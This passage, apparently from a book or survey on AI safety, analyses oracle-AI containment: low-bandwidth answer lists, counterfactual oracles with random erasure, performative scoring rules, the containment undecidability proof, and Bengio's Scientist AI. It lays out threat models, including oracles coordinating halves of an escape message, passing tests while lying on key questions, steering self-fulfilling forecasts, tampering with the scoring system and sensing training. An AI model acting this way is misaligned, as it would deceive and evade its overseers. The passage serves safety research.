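Bits measure how much such an answer can convey. One bit distinguishes two possibilities and each extra bit doubles the number, so *n* bits distinguish 2ⁿ. Five bits can pick out one of 32 answers, and 10 bits one of 1,024. The chemist with ten million compounds would need 24 bits to name one of them. Ten pages of English, the length Bostrom suggested, contain about 30,000 characters. They carry very roughly 30,000 bits, because each character of ordinary English adds only about one bit to what a reader could already guess.

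The list has to contain a good answer, but the overseers don't need to know which one it is, only that every answer is safe to read. An answer that is safe to read may still be dangerous to act on. The name of a compound is very unlikely to persuade anyone to let the oracle out, but the compound could still poison a patient. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument is about escape, so a hospital that used their oracle would still need to run its usual drug trials.

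The oracle also needs a reason to choose well. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking which company's shares will perform best over the next week. After the week is over, the overseers rank the companies and pay the oracle a reward of

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the rank of the one it chose. With 32 companies, choosing the best one earns 1, the second best earns 30/31, or about 0.97, and the worst earns 0.

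Some choices are harder to score. If a foundation asks which research project to fund and funds only that one, it has nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its own choice turned out. The foundation can judge this entirely subjectively, so it can get advice about goals that nobody can define in advance. But it has to pay for two projects, and if they take five years, it has to wait that long to find out whether the oracle deserved a reward.

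They also require the oracle's reward to be "episodic", meaning that the oracle must care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each safe but together lead to its escape. Engineers can check the list in the software, but it is much harder to check whether training has produced an oracle that really ignores everything after its next reward.

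### Why two safe answers can be unsafe together

Suppose the overseers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this can be dangerous even though each half is on a safe list.

The overseers have established only that each of 32 messages is safe on its own. Two in a row can form 32 × 32 = 1,024 longer messages, any of which might be harmful. Similarly, a pharmacist who knows that each of 32 medicines is safe by itself still doesn't know which are dangerous to take together.

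The two oracles don't need to communicate to exploit this. If a certain 10-bit message would lead people to release them, each can work out the message and supply its half. Both then get the large reward for escaping instead of the smaller one for a correct answer.

The overseers can prevent this if they can confirm the first half of the answer before they ask for the second. They run the first oracle, check its five bits, give it its reward and shut it down before starting the second oracle. The first oracle then has nothing to gain from planting half of a dangerous message, because the overseers would see that it was not half of the right answer.

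Whether they can do this depends on the question. If a town has one leaking pipe among 1,024, laid out in 32 districts of 32 pipes each, the first oracle can name a district, and engineers can close it off to see whether the water loss stops. If it does, they can safely ask the second oracle which pipe is leaking. By contrast, if doctors want a pair of medicines that cures a disease only when patients take both, they can't test the first choice until they have the second, so they would have to read all ten bits before checking any.

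The oracle helps less with questions that divide up so neatly. Without any oracle, the engineers could find the district in at most 31 tests and the pipe in at most another 31, for a total of 62. The two oracles reduce this to two tests, which saves a lot if each test costs a million pounds but not much if it takes five minutes. If the overseers trusted only one bit at a time, they would ask ten yes/no questions and run ten tests to confirm the answers. The oracle would then save no tests, because the engineers could also find the pipe in ten tests by themselves, by closing off half of the remaining pipes each time.

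Forecasts are an exception to this arithmetic. Anyone can learn next week's share prices by waiting a week, but the information is valuable only in advance. The overseers still have to wait for the result before they can safely ask for the other half of the answer.

### Why a yes or no cannot carry its own proof

Narrowing the output channel also removes a way to check the oracle's answers. Suppose a mathematician has a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes and asks the oracle for one of them. The answer takes about 1,000 bits, and an ordinary computer can confirm it with a single division. If the mathematician instead asks whether the smaller prime begins with a 7, the oracle can reply in one bit, but the mathematician has to trust the answer or find the prime without help.

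About a thousand yes/no questions would recover the whole prime, one binary digit at a time, and the mathematician could then do the division. But the oracle would have sent about 1,000 bits, the same as if it had given the prime all at once. Any evidence that would convince a reader who distrusts the oracle has to pass through the channel, and evidence takes up far more space than a yes/no answer. A formal proof, which a small program can verify step by step, may be thousands of lines long.

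Overseers who limit the oracle to one-bit answers have weaker ways to gain confidence in them. They can ask about events that will soon happen, or mix in questions whose answers they already know. A thousand correct answers would show that the oracle is capable of answering correctly, but a misaligned oracle that can recognise the tests can pass them all and mislead people only on the question that matters. Allowing longer answers would give people more to check, but it would also give the oracle more room to persuade them.

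### How yes and no can steer events

A one-bit answer can also change what it describes. Suppose a regulator asks whether a bank will fail this month. The bank is shaky but would otherwise survive. If the oracle says yes and the news gets out, depositors will withdraw their money, the bank will fail, and the regulator will record the prediction as correct.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions like this the worst to ask a low-bandwidth oracle, because the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. They recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". They add a blank answer to the list, which stands for the oracle saying nothing. A question is top answer preserving if the same entry would have the highest expected reward whether the oracle gave the blank answer or a real one. The question about the bank fails this test because "no" is the better answer if the oracle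 stays silent, but "yes" becomes the better answer once the oracle has said it. A question about tomorrow's rainfall passes because the forecast does not affect the rain. Another design, the counterfactual oracle, deals with the problem by rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer.

A series of answers gives the oracle more influence than a single answer, because each one affects what people do and ask next. Twenty yes/no answers can form just over a million different sequences. If the oracle has long-term goals, it could answer honestly for months and lie only at the few points where a lie would steer events toward them.

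An oracle limited to answering yes or no could in principle transmit an entire plan for taking over the world, because any plan can be written as a string of ones and zeros. But people would have to ask for each bit. At eight bits per character, a program of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions of the form "Is the next bit a 1?", which nobody would ask by accident. Someone who wanted a dangerous program could ask them on purpose, though, so a yes/no format offers little protection against misuse unless the overseers also limit how many questions each person can ask.

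If its overseers ask sensible questions, a yes/no oracle can only choose between courses of action they have already thought of. This makes it far safer than an oracle that writes ten pages. But the overseers consulted it because they could not foresee where those courses of action would lead, and a misaligned oracle could pick the one that ends worst.

### Whether a program could inspect the oracle first

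Ideally, operators would know that the oracle will do no harm before they switch it on. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, prove that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will do harm. Their proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever finish running on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this question correctly in every case.

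The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a procedure called Harm takes any program and its input, always finishes, and always reports correctly whether running that program would harm people. For any program T with input I, we can build a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful step exactly when T halts, so Harm's output would tell us whether T halts. This would solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist. A perfect containment procedure cannot exist either, because it would need Harm to block every dangerous program and allow all the others.

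The proof doesn't depend on the program being intelligent. It applies equally to phone apps, which people run every day without a general method for deciding which programs are harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues connect it to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could simulate any other program and would receive input as complex as the state of the world.

The theorem applies only to procedures that must judge every program correctly. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts, but a program that prints "hello" and stops clearly does. Overseers have to approve only one oracle, and they can choose a design that makes approval easier. They can also use a cautious procedure that rejects anything it can't prove safe. The theorem does not rule out such a procedure, which would reject many harmless programs but never approve a harmful one.

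Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers" to illustrate how hard inspection would be in practice. Among all simple programs of a given size, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before halting. The record holder they describe for programs with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, about 40 other five-state programs seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. Yet in 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, confirming that the record holder could not be beaten. People can therefore sometimes settle particular cases of an undecidable problem. This offers little reassurance about oracles, because programs with only five states took decades and a large language model has many billions of parameters.

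Engineers already verify some programs, such as those that schedule trains, but Alfonseca and colleagues say these methods work only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input, which seems to them unavoidable if it is to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

The point about programming languages is weak. Engineers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires, even though it is written in the general-purpose language C. The point about the state of the world is much stronger. Whether advice about an epidemic does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and nobody can write a formal specification of that.

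Designers can avoid part of this difficulty by verifying the box instead of the oracle. The software that passes on one of 32 permitted answers and discards everything else could be short enough to verify completely, however complicated the oracle is. The overseers would then know that each answer can carry at most five bits out through that channel. They still would not know whether the oracle chose its answer because it was true or because of what they would do after reading it.

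## Rewarding accuracy without rewarding influence

A verified box limits how much an oracle can say but doesn't change what it is trying to achieve. If training has produced an oracle that seeks a reward, the overseers may be able to choose a reward that it can't increase by misleading them. Premise 4 would then be false, because the oracle would have no reason to defeat its safeguards. Accuracy is the obvious reward for a forecaster, but it has a serious flaw, because a forecaster can also become more accurate by influencing the events it predicts.

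### How a forecaster gains by changing the outcome

A scoring rule converts a forecast and the eventual outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is a well-known example for yes/no questions. It counts "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If you think the chance of rain is 70%, forecasting 70% gives you an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The expected penalty is 0.25 if you forecast 50% and 0.30 if you forecast 100%.

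For an event with probability q and a forecast of p, the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. A weather forecaster can reduce only the error. But if people react to the forecast, the forecaster can also reduce the unpredictability by making the event almost certain or almost impossible.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast frightens them. In the example, publishing a forecast of p makes the probability of a run

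f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-confirming, meaning that publishing the forecast makes it exactly right. The Brier score gives these results:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI does best by announcing that a bank run is certain. The announcement is slightly false, and it makes a run almost certain. If the AI had instead forecast a 10% chance of a run, the bank would have had a 90% chance of avoiding one.

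Choosing a different scoring rule does not solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every proper scoring rule with a unique best answer fails in some cases, even when only one self-confirming forecast exists. They also simulated 948 randomly generated ways a forecast could influence which of five outcomes occurs. The best-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities by an average distance of 0.10.

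An oracle trained only on historical data has never been rewarded for influencing events, since its forecasts could not change the past. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways it might still learn to influence them. It might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Developers might keep the models with the best records, including models that got those records by influencing events. A model could also learn from historical data to pursue accuracy in general, and keep doing so after people start reading its forecasts.

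### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed "utility indifference", a forerunner of the design that Armstrong later proposed. It involves adjusting a machine's goals so that it values the future equally whether or not some event happens. If overseers had put explosives under the computer, a hostile machine would normally disable the explosives before it misbehaved. A machine that is indifferent to the explosion has no reason to do this, so the overseers could still destroy it. A comment in *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?* suggests also using indifference to make an AI "behave as if it believed that nobody would get to read its printout".

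Making a machine indifferent to an event can have strange effects if the machine controls whether the event happens. *AI indifference through utility manipulation* includes the example of a person made indifferent to dying tomorrow, who buys a lottery ticket and plans to commit suicide if it loses. The person will survive only if they win, and they regard dying as no worse than living.

The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke avoids this by leaving the event to chance. It works as follows:

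1. The overseers ask about a quantity F that will become known later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random process decides whether an "erasure event", E, occurs. The oracle must be unable to predict or influence it.
4. If there is no erasure, the overseers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits until F is known and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

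The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. For a numerical forecast, S can be −(F − o)², the negative of the squared error.

The oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by its expected score when one happens. It can't change the probability, so only the score matters. Its expected squared error in an erasure is

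(o − E[F | E])² + Var(F | E),

where E[F | E] is the expected value of F given an erasure, and Var(F | E) is its variance, a measure of how unpredictable F is. As with the Brier score, this is an error plus a measure of unpredictability. But nobody reads o in an erasure, so o cannot affect F, and the oracle can't make F any more predictable. The best it can do is set o = E[F | E], which is the value it would expect F to have if nobody read the answer.

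A message that would persuade its reader to release the oracle earns no reward. If someone reads the message, the oracle has already received a reward of zero, and if an erasure hides it, the automated system scores it as a bad forecast. This holds for answers of any length, so the overseers don't need to limit the oracle to a short list of answers, as they would with a low-bandwidth oracle, and they can ask many questions at once and add up the scores.

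The design also works for a regulator who wants to know whether a shaky bank will fail. When the forecast is erased, no depositor hears it, so the oracle can't improve its score by starting a run.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a forecast, the first company makes a profit of 25, the next 24, and so on down to 0. If the forecast is public, customers and investors react to it, and the company earns 70% of the profit it would have made otherwise plus 60% of the profit the oracle predicted.

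If the oracle publishes a forecast of 6 for the company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low. A forecast of 10.5 would be self-fulfilling, because the company would then earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It received a company's identity, predicted the company's profit, and learned only when its forecast was erased unread. Its error on unread forecasts fell to zero, so it learned to predict 6 for this company. Its error on published forecasts stayed above zero because publication changed the profits. An oracle that perfectly predicts profits when its forecasts go unread will have an average squared error of about 19 on published forecasts. It would forecast 25 for the most profitable company, which would earn 32.5 if that forecast were published.

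A network that learned from published forecasts would behave differently. If it forecast 6 and the profit turned out to be 7.8, it might forecast 7.8 next time. The profit would then be 8.88, and a forecast of 8.88 would lead to a profit of about 9.5. The forecasts would approach 10.5 without the network trying to influence anyone. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, such repeated correction leads to a self-confirming forecast. They consider it potentially safer than letting an oracle choose the forecast with the best score, because the result depends on where training happened to start and not on what the oracle would gain.

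The experiment confirms that training on erasures teaches a network to predict what would happen if no one read its prediction. It does not test whether the design would restrain a manipulative oracle, because a network this small could not have planned to manipulate anyone.

### What the overseers give up

If the erasure rate is 1%, the oracle gets one lesson for every hundred questions, so 500 lessons would take about 50,000 questions. Each lesson also comes only after the outcome is known, which might take three months for a share price and ten years for a climate policy. A higher rate would provide more lessons, but the overseers would lose more of the answers they asked for, including half of them at a rate of 50%.

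Developers can reduce this drawback by training the oracle on historical data first and using erasures only to keep it up to date, as a commenter on *Problems with counterfactual oracles* suggests. Another commenter warns against training the oracle on the zero reward it receives after an ordinary answer. Good and bad answers would both receive zero, and if erasures were rare enough, these misleading examples might prevent the oracle from learning anything. Developers can avoid this problem by skipping the training update after those answers.

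The question must also have an answer that a machine can score without any person seeing what the oracle wrote. A hospital that wants to know whether a treatment will work has to commit to testing the treatment even if an erasure hides the forecast. It can do this if chemists have already identified the compound. But if the oracle has to invent the compound, someone must make it before it can be tested, so the answer would affect the world even during an erasure. The hospital can therefore get forecasts about treatments it has already thought of, but it can't get new drugs this way.

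Research plans are difficult to score for the same reason. In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask either of the two oracle designs, and described an indirect way to choose among a million research projects. The overseers commit to funding two random teams if an erasure occurs and comparing them after a year. They then ask the oracle to predict which team would outperform others most consistently. But the team it names would be in the random pair only about twice in every million erasures, so the oracle would almost never get feedback on its choice.

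Wei Dai won the prize for this design. One of his entries asked the oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on an AI safety research forum during some future period if nobody saw its answer. Armstrong explained in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* that the best suggestions had the oracle report what people would have achieved by doing the work themselves. This could save years of work, but people could have found the answers anyway, so these proposals also leave the questions in premise 1 unanswered. The automated system would have to judge how similar two pieces of writing are, and Wei Dai acknowledged that the oracle might produce text that exploits flaws in the comparison software.

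Predicting text has another danger. One entrant suggested asking the oracle to predict the message its users would most want to send back from a week in the future. The entrant also pointed out that if a hostile AI took over during that week, it could write the message. A perfectly accurate oracle would then deliver that message to people in the present, even though the oracle had no goal of harming them.

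Even a good forecast describes a world in which nobody got the oracle's advice. This is useful for a warning, such as a forecast of 10,000 cases of a disease that prompts the government to prevent most of them. Such forecasts are much less useful if people rely on the oracle for most important decisions, because a world where it suddenly goes silent would be very different from theirs. A comment on *The germ of an idea*, an earlier post about indifference, raises the same concern that these predictions become less relevant the more the oracle benefits humanity.

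### Asking again, and other people's oracles

Suppose a finance minister urgently needs to know whether a currency will collapse, loses the oracle's answer to an erasure, and puts the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle can predict this, its best answer describes a world in which the minister reads the second oracle's forecast and acts on it, rather than a world without advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure.

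In a discussion of *Oracle paper*, a reader suggests that the oracle could assume that all its future answers will go unread too. The reply is that a long run of erasures would be very unlikely, and would probably make the person asking behave strangely. With a 1% erasure rate, three in a row would occur once in a million attempts. The oracle would base every answer on how a minister behaves after losing three answers in a row, which it would almost never have a chance to learn.

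Overseers who follow the rule still can't stop other people from running oracles. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices in a world where its own forecast is hidden but people can still read the other oracle's. If the oracles keep adjusting to each other's forecasts, they can end up with a self-confirming forecast, which the erasures were supposed to prevent.

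The fictional companies show how large this effect could be. Suppose two oracles make forecasts for the company that would earn 6, each forecast has an independent 1% chance of being erased, and the public reacts to whichever forecast it can see. When one forecast is erased, the other is still public 99% of the time, so both oracles would end up forecasting about 10.4, close to the self-confirming value of 10.5. If their owners used the same random process, both forecasts would be erased together, and the oracles would go back to forecasting 6. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) makes a similar point about coordinating the random numbers, but rival companies or governments might not agree to do this.

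### What the proof assumes

The proof shows that an oracle seeking this reward has no reason to manipulate its readers, assuming the oracle can't interfere with the scoring system. Wei Dai initially argued that this assumption was safe if the system only calculates the distance between a stored answer and the true value. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the score comes from a physical machine, and that making it hard to hack is the same problem as building a secure box. An oracle that wants the highest recorded score could try to break into that machine during an erasure. Wei Dai later changed his mind about this part of his argument.

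Training might produce a system that tries to make its answer as close as possible to the true value, or one that tries to make the machine record a perfect score. The two behave identically until the second finds a way to tamper with the machine, so overseers can't tell from good forecasts in training which one they have. Even the first system could improve its score by changing the value that the machine records as true. The design removes the incentive to deceive readers, but it still needs a box strong enough to protect the scoring.

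Like the low-bandwidth design, the proof needs an oracle that optimizes only for its reward on the current question. Otherwise the oracle might use the answers people do read to get easier questions later. Training that selects models for performance over many questions could encourage this directly. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model to reduce its error on each example, seems less likely to do so. Rubi and Johannes consider it plausible that training would produce an oracle that optimizes only for the current question, but they say current methods can neither guarantee this nor test for it.

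Random erasure does provide one guarantee that doesn't depend on the oracle's goals. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar scheme in which developers label a random selection of cases only after the system has responded. A system that can't predict which cases will be labelled can't behave well only in those cases, so its behaviour is the same on average in labelled and unlabelled cases.

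This guarantee is much weaker against an oracle that has acquired some other goal. At a 1% erasure rate, people would read an average of 99 manipulative answers before the automated system scored one. If a single answer could persuade someone to release the oracle, the first attempt would have a 99% chance of being read, and an oracle that valued its release far more than its score would take that chance.

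### Scoring forecasts that people do read

Later work has looked for ways to reward forecasts that people can use immediately. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model that also includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the right rule can make yes/no forecasts as accurate as desired if there is a known limit on how strongly they affect the outcome. But such a rule has to penalize errors at some probabilities enormously more than at others, and no rule can guarantee the same accuracy in every case with three or more outcomes.

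Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use the example of a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%. In their simplified case, distancing always prevents a large outbreak, and without distancing one always happens, so any single forecast is wrong. The oracle can instead forecast a large outbreak without distancing and a small one with it, and both forecasts are correct whatever the government does.

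But the oracle can now lie to influence which action people take. Suppose a hospital will use whichever of two treatments has the higher forecast chance of success. The real chances are 50% for treatment A and 25% for treatment B. If the oracle is honest, the hospital chooses A, and the oracle's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it falsely gives A a 20% chance, the hospital chooses B, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The hospital doesn't discover the lie because it never tries A.

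Hudson solves this by making two or more oracles compete. With two, each oracle's reward is its own score minus the other's, and for each treatment the hospital believes the more favourable forecast. If both oracles give a false forecast for A, the hospital chooses B and both get zero. But either one could do better by reporting A's true 50% chance. The hospital would then choose A, and the accurate oracle's expected penalty would be 0.25, compared with 0.34 for the other. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable treatment no longer helps either oracle, because it improves both scores equally.

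In Hudson's toy experiments, this kind of training made models more accurate, led to better choices, and could remove manipulative behaviour the models had already learned. His central proof assumes that every oracle knows the true probabilities and cares only about its score. If two copies of an oracle both wanted to escape, they could still agree on a lie.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot guarantee correct forecasts in general, even with a separate forecast for each action. One of their solutions is to estimate how unpredictable the outcome was and remove that part of the penalty, leaving only the part due to the forecaster's error. In the bank example, an honest forecast of 10% would receive no penalty, while announcing that a run is certain would receive a penalty of about 0.003, so the AI would no longer gain by exaggerating.

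Rewarding accuracy without rewarding influence requires at least two outcomes under the same conditions, because a single outcome can't separate the forecaster's error from bad luck. A traffic service could collect enough outcomes in a few days, but a regulator asking whether one bank will fail will get only one. Even with enough outcomes, if publishing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of failure would make that forecast accurate, all three forecasts would receive a perfect score. The AI could then choose 90%, which would probably ruin the bank.

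## Building an answerer without goals of its own

A scoring rule gives an oracle a goal, so the designer has to make honesty the best way to achieve it. A more ambitious way to deny premise 4 is to build a system that answers questions without pursuing any goal, even a good score. If this worked, overseers could ask for long, detailed answers without worrying that the system had chosen its words to influence them.

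### Answering as a search

In his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argued that a machine that only answers questions still needs goals to decide how to think. He was responding to people who reinvented the oracle, who he said usually began by suggesting that such a machine wouldn't need any. In his view, the machine has to plan what to learn, pick an answer from all possible responses, and improve its own code until it is intelligent enough. A random arrangement of the computer's memory would do none of this. The machine has to reach one of a very small set of outcomes, and he considered any process powerful enough to do that frightening to be around.

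He thought people overlook this because answering feels effortless. If someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't notice wanting anything, even though you used a carefully made watch and turned your head to read it, a skill you began learning as a baby.

Yudkowsky is right that answering questions takes optimisation, but his argument doesn't show that the system must optimise for something outside its box. A pocket calculator that multiplies two ten-digit numbers finds the one correct answer among about 10²⁰ possibilities, yet it has no goals for the outside world. Correct answers to harder questions are a smaller share of the possibilities, but a system can still optimise for a correct answer rather than for some state of the world.

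The argument is stronger against a machine that decides what to learn. More information and computing power are mostly outside the box, so a machine trying to improve its answers could start looking for ways to get these resources. A designer can avoid this by training the system on fixed data and leaving its code alone.

Yudkowsky said that giving a machine the goal of affecting nothing except through its answers is much harder than it sounds, though he did not say that an oracle was impossible. A spinning hard drive very slightly moves objects in the next room, and these small effects can grow into large ones. If the machine's instructions attach an infinite penalty to any outside effect, every option carries that penalty, and the machine has no basis for choosing between them.

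He also asked whether an oracle would care enough about the consequences of its answers to warn people about them. A system without goals would not. If a doctor asks only whether a drug shrinks tumours, the system could correctly say yes without mentioning that the drug also stops the heart. The overseers would have to think of each harm and ask about it.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for something similar, which he called "tool AI", in a 2012 essay criticising the institute where Yudkowsky worked. In his account, a tool and an agent both work out which action would best achieve some aim. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool displays it, along with its likely results and the alternatives. His main example was Google Maps, which suggests a route that the driver can ignore.

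Yudkowsky replied that the display is a difficult part of the problem. The programmers of Google Maps knew that drivers care about time and distance. A plan to cure cancer would have too many consequences to list, so the tool would have to work out which ones its users would want to know. To do that well, it would need a good model of what people value.

The reply points to a real weakness in Karnofsky's tool, which does the same planning as an agent. It searches for the action that scores best on the stated aim, and people then carry that action out, as Wilson warned in 2005. The reply is weaker against a system that only predicts. If doctors write the plan themselves and ask how likely it is to cause each of twenty harms, the machine does not search for a plan, though the doctors may still leave a harm off their list.

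### What Scientist AI would consist of

Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, leads the most developed attempt to design a pure predictor. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it Scientist AI and argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would have no goals and could only output probabilities. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

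They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A program that learns to report the probability of each diagnosis has no goal in this sense, but it acquires a preference if its designers give one diagnosis twice the weight of another. Chatbots acquire goals more easily. They learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward them for responses that people like. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, argues that training a model to please people means training it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs.

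Scientist AI has two parts. The first is a world model, which proposes theories that could explain the data and weights each one in proportion to

2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true.

A theory loses half its weight for every extra bit needed to state it, and gains weight if it predicts the data well. The second part is an inference machine. It takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct by taking a weighted average over the theories.

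Suppose a hospital asks how likely a drug is to harm a child, but only adults have taken it so far. Theory A takes 20 bits to state and gives the adult results a probability of 10%. Theory B takes 23 bits and gives them a probability of 40%. A starts with eight times the weight of B, but B predicts the data four times as well, so A ends up with two-thirds of the weight and B with one-third. If A predicts harm to 1% of children and B predicts harm to 40%, the inference machine should answer

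⅔ × 1% + ⅓ × 40% = 14%.

A system that committed itself to the more probable theory would have said 1%.

Nobody can list every possible theory, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate the average over them. Bengio and colleagues expect the world model to need relatively little real data and to generate artificial examples for training the inference machine. They compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page of code but playing well takes a large network.

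### How the designers hope to keep goals out

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a way of preparing the data called contextualization. If someone writes online that they would do anything to stay alive, an ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI's data would instead record that a particular person wrote the sentence on a particular date. The system would separately estimate whether the sentence is true. Only measurements, executed computations and proofs would enter the data as facts.

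The design also requires that training never reward the system for what its answers cause. Developers fix the training data beforehand and score the system on how well it accounts for that data. They must not choose between two trained versions by checking whose published forecasts were more accurate, because the better score might come from forecasts that influenced events. They can add the outcomes to the data for a later system, but not use them to train the current one.

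The formal version of this rule relies on symmetry. Suppose a number rises or falls by one each day, and any published forecast between 25% and 75% for a rise makes itself true. A forecaster trying to bring the number to 10 would forecast 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. But nothing here distinguishes up from down, so a forecaster without preferences has to treat 5 and −5 as mirror images. If it forecasts 75% at 5, it must forecast 25% at −5, which pushes the number away from 10. The rule would still let it steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

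When several forecasts would each come true if published, a separate program called the scaffold chooses between them using criteria that people have written. For the shaky bank, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-confirming, the scaffold could publish the 10%. As a guardrail, it also uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of some specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The whole system can therefore pursue an aim, such as avoiding bank runs, but the aim is in code that people can inspect.

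### Why they expect safety to hold as capability grows

More computation tends to make a misaligned agent more dangerous, because it can find better ways around its restrictions. Bengio and colleagues expect more computation to make Scientist AI safer. Given the data and the rule for weighting theories, each consistent question has one correct probability as its answer, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. A system that always gave that probability could not choose an answer for its effects.

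No real system will be that accurate, so in 2026 Bengio and colleagues tried to bound the danger from imperfect systems. They group possible predictors by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training could increase that share within a group. They prove that the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R.

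They argue that R should be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires it to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figure is only an illustration. But without independence there is little reason to expect a number nearly that small, because a single hidden goal could produce all 10,000 errors. If one in a million equally accurate predictors had such a goal, R would be at least one in a million, no matter how many errors the harm required.

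C is also uncertain. Training finds accurate networks even though they are extraordinarily rare among random ones, and nobody knows whether it also favours networks with goals over equally accurate networks without them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large but could not by themselves prove it small. The theorem also does not cover harm from isolated honest mistakes, and one mistake may be enough to poison a patient.

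### What LawZero had built by late 2026

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. By late 2026 it had published a design and a safety argument but had not demonstrated a working Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), a sympathetic Canadian feature, reports that LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027. The system will first be used as a guardrail that checks what other companies' AI systems are about to do.

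LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered perfectly. They could also learn from examples to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used during training. The researchers discuss the possibility that a model could sense when it is being trained, which would help a misaligned oracle behave well only at those times. The experiment did not test whether a Scientist AI would be free of goals.

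Bengio told 80,000 Hours that building honesty into a system only requires changing the training objective and the way developers process the data. Most of the work on both changes remains to be done. The 2026 safety argument lists what contextualization, the data-processing change, must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. For the training objective, the 2025 proposal relies on methods that researchers had tried only on specialised problems with short theories, using networks much smaller than the leading models. *From Observation to Insight* (2026), which proposes a similar explanatory world model, finds that no existing method builds a complete one.

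### Different systems that fit the same data

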